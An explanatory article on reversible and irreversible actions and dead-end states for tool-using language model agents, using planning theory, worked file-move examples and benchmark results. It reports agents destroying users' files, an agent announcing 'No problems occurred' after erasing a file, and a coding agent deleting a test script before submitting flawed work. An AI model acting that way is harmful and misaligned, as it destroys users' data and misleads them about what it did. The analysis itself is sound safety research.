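# Reversibility and dead-end states in tool-using language model agents

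## What is an agent's task, and what does a tool call change?

A language model agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may be search engines, file editors, databases or the command line of somebody's computer. Many tool calls only read information, but others change something, for example by overwriting a file, cancelling an order or sending a payment. Some of these changes are easy to undo, some are permanent, and a few leave the agent unable to do what the user wanted. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from automated planning, an older branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal.

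*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a bug report by a user of the code editor Cursor, describes a renaming task that destroyed the files. The user asked Cursor's agent to rename about 883 JPEG images in a folder and leave about 250 other files alone. The agent wrote a short script that was supposed to copy the numbers from each image's old name into its new one. The script read those numbers from a variable that the bash shell fills in, but the user's Mac was running a different shell, zsh, so the variable was empty. Every image got the same new name, and each one replaced the image before it, until only one file of about 50 KB remained. The user looked for a local backup snapshot and found none.

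The agent destroyed the files its task was about, even though nobody had asked for a deletion and each step of the script was an ordinary rename. To say exactly what went wrong, we need a description of the task that separates what the agent did, what changed as a result, and what the agent could see of that change.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model into an agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file". The harness executes the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and returns the result to the model, which can then make another call. The cycle repeats until the task is finished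 or the user ends the session, which can take hundreds of rounds.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have built-in tools for common operations like reading, writing and searching files. They also have a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. One shell call can contain a whole script, so an agent that uses a script to rename 883 files makes hundreds of changes before the model reads any output.

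The model has only the record of the session to carry information from one call to the next. In the two coding agents that *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) examines, each turn produces the model's reasoning text, one or more tool calls and their outputs. The next request to the model includes the information from all completed turns. This record and any notes the agent keeps make up the agent's knowledge state. The world state is the condition of everything outside the agent that its tools can read or change.

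The agent's record of a session can stop matching the files on disk, because a harness may shorten the record to save space. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* tests this by replacing the content of a turn with a one-line note, in one setting before the model has seen the tool's output. The files stay as the turn left them. Records also lose content in ordinary use. Among 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, Zhong and colleagues counted 28 in which the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context, which can happen when the harness compacts a long session.

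### The task as a formal object

Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, define a task as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, O, Ω⟩ with a starting state S0 and a goal specification G. The tuple is a version of the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Its parts are these:

- S is the set of states, the situations that the agent can modify through its actions.
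- A is the set of actions. For the agents in question, an action is a tool call.
- T: S × A → S is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state.
- O is the set of observations, and Ω: S × A → O is the observation function, which determines what the agent gets to read after an action.
- S0 is the state in which the task begins.
- G is an instruction or question in ordinary language.

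Here each action in each state has exactly one result, instead of the transition probabilities in the textbook version, and a goal replaces the numerical reward.

For a task that requires changing the world, G corresponds to a set of goal states within S, and the agent succeeds if the current state is one of them. (A later section covers the other kind of task, which ends in an answer to a question.) How directly G describes the goal states varies a great deal. Hartmann and Koller contrast "Green triangle west of a red circle", which nearly describes the final picture, with a request to play a Spotify playlist that has enough songs for today's workout. For the playlist, the agent has to find out how long the workout is before it can tell which states are goal states.

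### A file to move

A small example illustrates the definitions, and later sections return to it. A file is on an old server, and the agent's goal is for it to exist only on a new one. The agent has four tools: copy, which copies the file from the old server to the new one; copy back, which does the reverse; delete source, which removes the file from the old server; and delete copy, which removes it from the new one. There are no backups and no other tools. There are four possible states, and the table shows where each tool leads from each state. A dash means the tool changes nothing in that state.

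| State | Where the file exists | copy | copy back | delete source | delete copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (start) | old server only | S1 | – | S3 | – |
| S1 | both servers | – | – | S2 | S0 |
| S2 (goal) | new server only | – | S1 | – | S3 |
| S3 | neither server | – | – | – | – |

The table gives the complete transition function T. The shortest way to the goal is to copy the source and then delete it, which takes the agent from S0 through S1 to S2. Deleting the source first takes the agent to S3 instead. The next section covers what the empty last row means for the agent.

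An action is admissible in a state if executing it there leads to a transition, and Hartmann and Koller write A(s) for the set of admissible actions in state s. In S0 the set contains copy and delete source; in S1 it contains the two delete tools. An action's preconditions are the conditions a state must satisfy for the action to work, and its effects are what it changes. Delete source has one precondition, that the file exists on the old server, and one effect, that it no longer does. Copy needs a file on the old server and none on the new one. A real computer would allow a second copy, but this would replace an identical file and leave the state at S1, so the repeat is not admissible under this definition.

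T takes both a state and an action because the same action can have different effects in different states. For example, `delete source` completes the task in S1 but destroys the only copy of the file in S0. Zhong and colleagues note that real command-line programs can likewise have different effects depending on their arguments and environment.

Four states are a simplification, and whether an action looks reversible can depend on what the state includes. In November 2026 a Claude agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox. If a model of that task included only his own folder, it would show the notes as gone. If it also included the Dropbox copy, it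 would have another action, restore, though perhaps only the professor could take it.

### What the agent knows in advance, and what it sees afterwards

An agent needs some knowledge of T to choose well. In a few artificial tasks it has complete knowledge, such as those written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for planning problems that specifies every precondition and effect. If the state is also fully visible, a program can search for a solution without acting in the environment. Most tools come with much less information, typically a sentence or two of documentation.

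Hartmann and Koller use a distinction from planning research to describe what an agent can learn from such documentation. An action's planning-time effect is what the agent can know before acting, and its execution-time effect is what the agent can observe only once the action has run. For a tool that fetches a user's password, the planning-time effect is that the agent will receive a password, and the execution-time effect is that the password is "1234". In the Cursor case, the script's planning-time effect was that every image would get a new name. Every image did, but the execution-time effect was that all the new names were the same. According to the user, the agent did not check the file count or look for duplicate names before or after running the script.

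Each execution returns an observation. A state is fully observable if the observation gives the agent perfect information about it (Ω(s, a) = s), and partially observable otherwise. Full observability is rare outside board games and small synthetic worlds. An agent on a real computer sees only parts of the state, such as a directory listing or an error message, and has to infer the rest.

Partial observability alone can ruin the file move. Suppose somebody else may have already copied the file, and the agent has looked only at the old server, where it sees the file. That observation fits S0 and S1 equally well, so the agent cannot tell whether delete source will finish the job or destroy the file. It could find out by listing the files on the new server. That call adds only to the agent's knowledge state, whereas the four tools in the table all perform mutating actions, which change the world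 state.

Failed calls can also give the agent information, and how much depends on the environment. A call may fail because the state does not meet its preconditions, or because the action does not exist, for example when an argument has the wrong type. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form, an agent that tries an impossible action reads "Nothing happens." In one version of Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the agent gets a message it can act on, such as that it cannot put one block on another because the second is not clear.

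A call that runs even though its intended preconditions fail is worse than either. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had destroyed his files while reorganising them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent moved the files one by one as if the folder existed. An Ars Technica report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, explains that when the destination folder does not exist, Windows renames the file to the name intended for the folder. Each file therefore overwrote the previous one, and all but one were lost.

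"Move this file into the folder" was inadmissible because the folder did not exist. But the command had a second meaning whose preconditions did hold, and the computer carried that out. From the first failed command on, the agent's knowledge state included a folder that was missing from the world state, and each further call made this mismatch more damaging. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their 290 reports that neither users nor agents can reliably determine what a command does to the file system. In one report, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

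### Benchmarks, runs and resets

Most of the systematic evidence about agents comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and an environment in which the tools work. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", the complete record of it a "transcript", and the final state of the environment the "outcome". In its example of an agent that books flights, the transcript may end with the statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

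A final-state check scores a run by its outcome. For the file move, a scoring program would look at both servers after the agent has stopped and pass the run only in S2. An agent that stops in S1 and reports a successful move has failed, because the old file is still there. Some benchmarks instead compare the agent's calls with a reference sequence. Hartmann and Koller consider this a conservative measure, since it treats only one sequence as correct when most tasks have several. An agent that copies the file, deletes the copy, copies the file again and then deletes the source makes two unnecessary calls but still ends in S2.

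The environment is part of the test. Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between its most and least generously equipped setups when only the infrastructure configuration changed. Runs are therefore comparable only if they use similar machines as well as the same files.

A model's outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators usually run each task several times, and each run needs the same starting state. A reset returns the environment to that state, S0, between runs. Here, the test program puts the file back on the old server and clears the new one. Without a reset, a run that followed a failure in S3 would have no file to move, and one that followed a success would start with the goal already reached.

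The usual statistics for repeated attempts are pass^k, which Anthropic defines as the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has a pass^3 of about 42% (0.75³) and a pass@3 of about 98% (1 − 0.25³). Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, so each must start from an intact S0 whatever happened in the earlier ones. The Cursor user had one folder of images and no snapshot to restore, so only the first attempt at that task counted.

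## When can an action be undone, and when is a goal out of reach for good?

The last row of the file-move table, S3, is empty because neither server has the file and none of the agent's four tools changes anything. The agent can't return to its previous state, and it can't reach the goal. Planning researchers treat these as separate problems because either can occur without the other. An action is irreversible if the agent can't undo it, and a state is a dead end if the agent can't reach the goal from it.

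### Ways back

An action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of further actions restores that state exactly. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, write γ(s, a) for the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s. (This is the function that Hartmann and Koller call T.) Action a is reversible in s if there is a sequence of actions π for which

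γ(γ(s, a), π) = s

The inner term is the state after a, and π leads from there back to s. If such a sequence exists in every state where the agent can take the action, the action is universally reversible. If it exists in none of them, the action is universally irreversible. Many actions are neither. In the file move, this is true of both delete tools:

| Action | Taken in | Leads to | Way back |
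|---|---|---|---|
| copy | S0 | S1 | delete copy |
| copy back | S2 | S1 | delete source |
| delete source | S1 | S2 | copy back |
| delete source | S0 | S3 | none |
| delete copy | S1 | S0 | copy |
| delete copy | S2 | S3 | none |

The agent can undo "delete source" in S1 but not in S0, so a claim that an action is reversible must also specify the state.

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general framework. It includes a stricter notion, uniform reversibility, which requires the same sequence of actions to work from every relevant state. Suppose a tool sets a document's access to "private", whatever it was before. The agent can undo the change by setting access back to "public" if the document was public, or to "team" if the team had access. But both cases look exactly alike after the change, so no single sequence restores both.

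An agent that changes a setting without reading the old value cannot tell which undo is right, even though its tools allow one. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) carries over a general result of this kind from earlier work: if an action changes something that its preconditions do not mention, no single reverse policy can guarantee a return to every possible prior state, because different prior states may have merged into one.

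Chrpa and colleagues found a simple test for actions that change only the variables mentioned in their preconditions. One sequence reverses such an action from every state exactly when there is a reverse sequence that involves only those variables. Their example is a truck that drives from A to B on one-way roads. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, those two drives always bring the truck back. If no route leads from B to A, the drive is universally irreversible. If the truck can enter only free locations, however, the return route through C works only when C is free. The preconditions for driving from A to B do not mention C, so the drive is no longer uniformly reversible from every state. Delete source also fails the test, because its one precondition is about the old server, while copy back also needs a file on the new one.

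### Making good what has no exact inverse

Exact restoration is a high standard for an agent that books flights and sends messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore places compensable actions between reversible and irreversible ones. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. For example, the agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee or send a correction after a mistaken email. An irreversible action, such as settling a financial transaction or deleting unique data without a backup, has no compensation or only a prohibitively expensive one. The idea of compensation comes from databases, where each step of a long transaction called a saga has a compensating step. *Task-State Governance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A cancellation message can counterbalance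 an erroneous notification, but nothing restores deleted account archives.

Under the planning definition, compensable actions also count as irreversible, because compensation doesn't restore the prior state. For agents, it is more useful to call an effect irreversible only if nobody can undo it or acceptably compensate for it. This definition depends on someone's judgement of what is acceptable. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes five graded labels for real tools, gives the example of a deleted public message that readers may still remember. Whether deleting it is enough depends on the message's content.

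Zhai and colleagues assign a reversibility class to each action, but the same delete command can fit two of their descriptions. They list creating and deleting a file as an inverse pair, and deleting unique data as irreversible. Creating a file and then deleting it restores the original state. But if an agent deletes an existing file, it can recreate that file only if the contents still exist somewhere.

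Canonaco and colleagues also require exact restoration, but they limit the total cost of the actions used to achieve it. In their example, every action by an online shopping agent has a cost of 1, except returning an item, which has a cost of 10. If an order has not shipped, the agent can get back to a full cart by cancelling, searching and adding the item again, at a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return the item before searching and adding it again, at a total cost of 12. This exceeds a recovery budget of 11, so with that budget the order is not reversible even if everything goes well.

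The product can become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, and the agent must then search again, perhaps many times. In the planning literature, an action is weakly reversible if some sequence of events leads from each of its outcomes back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each state, guarantees that return, assuming that any outcome that stays possible eventually occurs. Placing the order is strongly reversible, but the number of steps needed to undo it in the worst case has no upper limit. Adding an item to the cart takes one step to undo, whatever the outcome. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could add items to the cart freely and ask a human before placing an order.

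The model does not include the shopper's bank balance. If it did, and the return carried a fee, the return would no longer restore the prior state. It would only compensate for the order.

### Ways forward

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) defines a dead end as a reachable state from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal. Whether a state is a dead end therefore depends on the goal. S3 is a dead end if the goal is to move the file, but it would be the goal state if the goal were to have the file gone from both servers.

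A reversible action cannot take an agent from a solvable state into a dead end, because the agent could undo the action and then follow a plan that worked from the earlier state. Any action that does take an agent from a solvable state into a dead end therefore cannot be exactly undone.

An agent can lose a reachable goal only through an irreversible action, but not every irreversible action puts the goal out of reach. If a user asks an agent to send an email, sending it is irreversible and completes the task. In Tireworld, a planning benchmark about changing flat tyres, no action deflates a wheel once the agent has inflated it. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) shows that this does no harm, since neither the goal nor any other action needs a flat wheel.

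An agent can also reach a dead end without changing anything. While it compares prices, somebody else may buy the last seat on the only suitable flight. The starting state may itself be a dead end, as when a user asks for a file that no longer exists on either server.

Compensable actions can also cause dead ends. Suppose a user allows 300 euros for a trip, and the agent books the wrong flight for 200. It cancels and gets back all but 30 euros, a loss the user may well accept. But if the right flight costs 280 euros, the agent can't book it with the remaining 270 and so can't finish the task.

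### Tools, permissions and time

Suppose the old server has a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the agent gets a fifth tool, restore. If the agent deletes the source too early and reaches S3, it can restore the file, return to S0 and do the job properly. S3 is no longer a dead end and the deletion is now reversible, although the delete command hasn't changed.

A claim that a state is a dead end is incomplete unless it specifies whose actions count. If only an administrator is allowed to restore files, the agent can't recover them alone but can with the administrator's help. The law professor who got his notes back through Dropbox was in a similar position.

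Time also matters, because the bin empties after a set number of days. An accurate description splits S3 into a series of states, one for each number of days left. The agent can recover the file from any of these states, but not after the bin empties. An agent that only waits will therefore pass from a solvable state into a dead end without calling a tool.

If the state included the clock, no action would be reversible, since no tool can turn the clock back. Server logs cause the same problem, because copying a file and then deleting the copy adds two lines to the log. Whoever models the task has to decide which differences matter. For such cases, Hoffmann has a weaker condition called "at least invertible". An action meets it if a second action restores everything the first one removed, even if some extra facts remain true. In one of his domains, every move marks the destination as visited,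 and moving back does not erase the mark. The agent doesn't return to exactly the same state, but it can still do everything it could do before the move.

### When actions can fail by chance

So far, each tool in the file move has always had the same result in a given state. Now suppose the copy tool fails silently in 10% of calls, so the agent reads "done" but no file arrives. An agent that copies once and deletes the source without checking for the copy ends in S2 with probability 0.9 and in S3 with probability 0.1.

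A more careful agent lists the files on the new server after each copy and tries again if the file is missing. The chance that a copy is in place after n attempts is 1 − 0.1ⁿ, which is 0.99 for two attempts, 0.999 for three, and approaches 1 as the agent keeps trying. The agent deletes the source only after it has seen the copy, so it never enters S3, and if it gives up after three attempts, the file is still on the old server. The formula assumes that failures are independent. If the new server's disk is full, every retry will fail and checking won't raise the success rate, but it will still prevent the agent from deleting the only copy.

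Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, extend the definition of a dead end to such cases. (MDPs are Markov decision processes, here in the textbook version with transition probabilities.) For a policy π, let Pπ(s) be the probability that an agent following π from state s ever reaches the goal. The value of the state is the best that any policy can achieve:

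P\*(s) = maxπ Pπ(s)

A dead end is a state with P\*(s) = 0. With the unreliable copy tool, P\*(S0) is 1 because checking and retrying eventually succeeds. P\*(S3) is 0. The agent that deletes without checking has a success probability of 0.9 from S0. Its 0.1 chance of failure is due to its policy, since a better policy was available from the same state with the same tools.

The standard theory of such problems defines the best policy as the one with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, and it assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Dead ends violate this assumption. The expected cost from a dead end is infinite, so the usual algorithm, which updates its cost estimates until they settle, never finishes. Kolobov and colleagues define three classes of problem to handle this.

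In the mildest class, dead ends exist, but the agent can avoid all of them from its starting state. The file move belongs to this class if the agent checks first.

In the second class some risk is unavoidable, but a dead end has a finite price D. Somebody holds an expensive concert ticket and remembers it only on the day, when the concert is a flight away. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular flight with a layover is far cheaper, but they might miss the connection. Since the most they can lose is the price of the ticket, Kolobov and colleagues reason, they should take the regular flight. The formula for the cost J of a state lets the agent pay D and give up wherever carrying on would cost at least as much:

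J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

Here C is the cost of an action, T is the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over those states.

In the file-move example, the better policy depends on D, the penalty for losing the file, measured in tool calls. Suppose every copy, check and deletion counts as one call. Copying and deleting without checking then has an average total of 2 + 0.1D. The careful agent needs 1/0.9 rounds of copying and checking on average and then one deletion, about 3.2 calls in total. Checking therefore has the lower total when D exceeds about 12.

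The third class covers dead ends with infinite cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. Every policy then has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between them. The climbers should instead maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and use the cost of the successful runs only to break ties.

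A large enough finite penalty D for reaching a dead end leads to the same choices as an infinite one. A smaller penalty can give odd results. In one of the paper's examples, the first action costs 1 and has an even chance of reaching the goal or a dead end, while the second costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, the first costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average, so the theory rates the two actions as equally good even though the first fails half the time. The paper offers no principled way to choose D, but in its tests on 21 benchmark problems, a guess of 500 was always high enough, and the computation was at least ten times faster than with an infinite penalty.

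### Which dead ends a planning program can recognise

A planning program searches through simulated states before anyone acts, and it can save a lot of time by discarding dead ends. Many programs estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the task, in which actions can make facts true but never false. In the easier version of the file move, the "delete source" action would clear the old server but leave the file there to be copied. If even the easier task has no solution from some state, the real task has none either, so the estimate is infinite and the program can safely discard the state. A state with a finite estimate may still be a dead end, because the real task can be unsolvable even when the easier one has a solution.

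Hoffmann used this to sort 30 planning domains, or families of related tasks, into four classes:

| Class | Condition | Domains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Every step has a single step back | 10 | Logistics: loading and unloading packages |
| Harmless | Some step has no single step back, but there are no dead ends | 10 | Tireworld: inflating a wheel |
| Recognised | There are dead ends, and the estimate is infinite in all of them | 4 | Rovers: a rover that cannot reach the lander takes the only soil sample |
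| Unrecognised | At least one dead end has a finite estimate | 6 | Mystery: trucks have used up too much fuel |

*Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) explains that a domain belongs to the class of its worst instance, so one unrecognised dead end in one task puts the whole domain in the last class. The first class, undirected, is narrower than reversibility because a single action must be able to undo each action. A truck on a one-way ring road from A to B to C and back to A can reverse every drive by going round, but no single drive takes it back, so the domain is harmless rather than undirected.

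The original file move is in the third class. Both copy tools need a file on one of the servers, and from S3 there is none, even in the easier version, so the estimate is infinite. The example moves into the fourth class if the agent has two files to move and two transfer credits, and each copy uses one credit. If the agent copies the first file and then deletes that copy, it still has two files to move but only one credit left, which is a dead end. In the easier version, copying a file does not use up a credit, so one credit is enough for both copies and the estimate stays finite. Mystery's trucks have the same problem with fuel.

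In the six domains of the last class, Hoffmann could construct arbitrarily long chains of dead-end states that look solvable according to the estimate. A planning program that enters one loses computing time and can then return to an earlier simulated state, but an agent that has actually spent the credit cannot go back.

### Why detection is hard in general

An exact test would catch the dead ends that the estimate misses. The obvious one is to list every reachable state and look for a path from each to the goal, but the number of states grows very quickly. With 30 files, each on the first server, the second, both or neither, there are 4³⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. The files in this example do not affect each other, so a program can check them one at a time, but that may not work once they compete for disk space or transfer credits.

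Hoffmann and Nebel prove that deciding whether a planning task is free of dead ends is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the task. No known algorithm can decide this for every task in polynomial time, and there probably isn't one.

The proof adds one action to an arbitrary planning task, which returns the world to its starting state from anywhere. If the original task has a solution, the new task has no dead ends, because the agent can always go back to the start and follow that solution. If the original has no solution, the new one has none either, and its starting state is a dead end. A fast test for dead ends would therefore also be a fast test for whether a task has any solution, a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete. The added action is a reset, like the one benchmarks perform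 between runs. An agent that could call it during a run would never be in a dead end on a solvable task.

Chrpa and colleagues note that deciding whether an action is reversible is just as hard, since it requires deciding whether a plan exists that leads back. Real tools make the problem harder because they take parameters, so one delete tool represents as many actions as there are files. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide reversibility for such tools in every case if arbitrary logical formulas may describe the states of interest. With a fixed set of objects, an algorithm exists, but it may need exponentially growing memory. The strictest version, in which one sequence of actions must work from every state, is easier and is again PSPACE-complete.

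These are worst cases, and partial tests often succeed. If every action has a suitable inverse, a program can establish this in polynomial time and conclude that there are no dead ends. A domain that fails this test may still have no dead ends. Tireworld, for example, has none, but it fails because no action deflates a wheel.

Canonaco and colleagues ran partial tests on 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains with uncertain outcomes. They certified 900 actions as at least weakly reversible, and also put an upper limit on the cost of a guaranteed return for 383 of those. They certified 158 as irreversible from every state. They could not classify the remaining 813 (43%), even though these domains, unlike most real tools, come with a complete description of every action's preconditions and effects.

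## Why are tasks that only gather information different?

A tool call that only reads, such as listing the files on a server, raises none of these difficulties. The agent has nothing to undo, and it can still take every action it could take before the call.

Hartmann and Koller see a fundamental difference between tasks that change the world and tasks that only collect or transform information. An agent that can change the world can make an action it needs inadmissible. If it has locked a door, for example, it must unlock the door before it can walk through. Sometimes no such repair exists. In GoldMiner, a planning puzzle set in a mine, the agent has to destroy stones to expose gold, and careless use of the laser destroys the gold as well. An agent that only collects or transforms information can't have this problem, they argue, because learning something never makes a later action inadmissible.

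### Why a read cannot create a dead end

To see why this should hold, write the state as a pair (w, k) of the world state w and the knowledge state k, here a set of facts. A mutating action changes w. A read leaves w alone and adds a fact f:

(w, k) → (w, k ∪ {f})

Suppose some plan reaches the goal from (w, k). The same plan also works from (w, k ∪ {f}), because each step acts on the same world state and the agent knows at least as much as before. A read therefore can't take the agent from a solvable state into a dead end.

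The previous section described an easier version of planning tasks, in which actions can make facts true but never false. A task that consists only of reads has this form. It can contain a dead end only if it was unsolvable from the start, for example because no document the agent can access has the answer.

The argument depends on some strong assumptions. The agent must be able to make unlimited calls, and its reads must not change the environment. The facts it gathers must be true and stay available to it. Finally, the answer must be the only thing that matters, regardless of how the agent reached it.

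### What the goal is, and what the agent can change

Hartmann and Koller sort benchmarks by whether the goal is a world state or an answer. When the goal is an answer, the agent succeeds by taking one of a set of correct actions, usually submitting the right answer. A separate column in their table records whether the agent can change the world.

The table covers 24 tasks. Sixteen have a world state as their goal, and in all of these the agent can change the world. Of the eight that ask for an answer, seven have the mark for "cannot change the world". The two properties go together so often that it is easy to take them for one, but they are separate:

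| | Agent can change the world | Agent can only gather information |
|---|---|---|
| Goal is a world state | AppWorld, OSWorld, ALFWorld | none |
| Goal is an answer | EmbodiedQA | HotpotQA, GAIA, ToolBench |

In AppWorld the agent runs everyday applications such as email and shopping through code, and in OSWorld it operates a desktop computer. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GAIA's questions draw on text, images and spreadsheets, and ToolBench gives the agent live web services for topics like finance and films. The top right cell is empty because an agent that can't change the world could succeed at a task that requires a particular world state only if that state already held or somebody else brought it about.

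EmbodiedQA is the exception because its agent changes the world state even though its goal is to answer a question. The agent moves through a simulated building to find out, for example, whether there is a bathtub in the bathroom, and every step changes its position, which is part of the world state.

Walking around is fairly harmless, but it is riskier to give an agent a question that requires only reading and a tool that can do much more. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has eight test environments, including a Linux command line where some tasks are plain questions, such as how many files the directory `/etc` contains. The agent answers by running shell commands, and the same shell would let it delete the files before counting them. The mark for GAIA has the same limitation, since an agent given GAIA's questions and an unrestricted shell can also change its environment.

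### A database task with the wrong label

AgentBench also has a database environment, which Hartmann and Koller place among the tasks where the agent answers questions and cannot change the world. They describe the task as reading from database tables, but they define its action space as all valid commands in SQL, the standard database language, including those that overwrite and delete data.

Liu and colleagues divide the database tasks into select, insert and update tasks, and the label is wrong for the last two. For a select task, the scoring program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For the other two types, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the table's contents, and compares it with the hash of the correctly modified table. The overall score is the plain average of the success rates for the three types, so tasks that require changing the database carry two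 thirds of the weight. The mistake probably comes from the original datasets, which contained only questions. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to generate the insert and update tasks.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes one such task. The agent has to add a row for a football match between the Sydney Swans and the GWS Giants, with "41,000" in the crowd column. The model GLM-5.1 wrote "41000" instead. When the task is to answer a question, AgentBench accepts 5, "5.0" and "+5" as the same number, but a hash comparison treats "41000" and "41,000" as different. The agent could still correct this row before finishing, but it couldn't restore rows that it had overwritten without reading them first.

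*LifelongAgentBench* (2025) also mixes the two goal types in one database environment. Its scoring program checks the submitted result for query tasks and a hash of the database for tasks that insert, delete or update records. Assigning a whole benchmark to one type can therefore be too coarse, and it is safer to classify each task by what it requires and what its tools permit.

### Hard cases

The argument that reads are harmless can fail even when a task only involves looking things up. The most common dead ends come from the rules of the test. In AgentBench, submitting an answer ends the run, so the agent can't recover from a wrong submission. In the database environment, a reply in the wrong format also counts as an immediate failure. No data is lost in these cases, and outside a test the user could usually just ask again.

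Limits on the number of queries can create dead ends earlier in the run. AgentBench's command-line tasks allow eight rounds by default, so the number of remaining rounds is part of the state, and every read lowers it. An agent that needs three more lookups, each in its own round, but has only two rounds left can't finish the task, just like the agent that ran out of transfer credits. A price per query also acts as a limit if the budget is fixed, but not if the user keeps paying.

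Opening a one-time link looks like a read, but it changes the environment because the link then expires. If the link shows a password and the agent notes it, the agent has lost nothing it needs. But if the harness cuts off long outputs, as AgentBench's command line does, the part the agent needed may be gone. The agent is then at a dead end unless it can find the information elsewhere or get a new link.

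HTTP, the standard for web traffic, calls a request method "safe" if the client is essentially only asking to read. Such a request may still have side effects, as a passage quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains. Most servers log each request, and selecting an advertisement often charges an advertising account. Under the standard, the client did not ask for the side effect and "cannot be held accountable for it", but that doesn't help an agent that needs a link that has expired.

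Queries can also leak information. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine a company's private documents with public web pages. The companies and documents are synthetic. A language model acting as an adversary sees only the agent's web queries and tries to work out what the private documents contain. In one example, the agent searches twice for the online traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Each query looks harmless alone, but together they suggest that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

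In tests with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the adversary recovered at least part of some private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training that rewarded only research success made the leaks worse. When Gurung and colleagues added a penalty for queries that leaked, leakage fell to 6.5% while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%, so the agent didn't need to disclose as much to answer.

Disclosing a secret is irreversible, since no tool can make the adversary forget a query. The agent can still answer the research question, so the disclosure is a dead end only if the goal also includes keeping the information private. In that case, whether a query is harmful depends on earlier queries, just as the effect of "delete source" depends on whether a copy exists.

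The last case is misleading material in the agent's context. A false statement on a web page, or a wrong conclusion the agent has drawn, doesn't make any action inadmissible. The agent can still consult another source, so the best possible policy still succeeds, though the actual agent may do much worse. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a coding agent that saw some non-zero numbers in its test output and took them as proof that it had fixed a bug. It overlooked the remaining errors, deleted the test script and submitted its work.

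Misleading context can therefore hinder an agent, possibly a lot, but the harness can often remove the material or restart the agent without it. Zhai and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's context, which a harness can roll back, from the world, which it can roll back only in part. In practice, problems in the context and in the world often occur together, and Recovery-Bench, which a later section covers, starts agents from what a failed run has left behind.

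### How much a wrong change costs

If actions that change data are riskier than actions that only read it, mistakes in the first kind should explain more failures than mistakes in the second. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SABER* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. They separated mutating actions, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from non-mutating ones.

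For each run, they counted the actions of both kinds and compared the counts with those of a successful reference run. If the reference has two mutating actions and the agent takes one or three, the mutating distance is 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each distance while the other stays fixed. The table gives the change in the odds for each additional mismatch.

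| Domain | Model | Mutating action | Non-mutating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5 | −87% | −4% |
| Airline | Qwen3-Thinking | −91% | −11% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | −96% | −19% |
| Retail | GPT-5 | −65% | −1% |
| Retail | Qwen3-Thinking | −55% | −2% |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4 | −92% | −9% |

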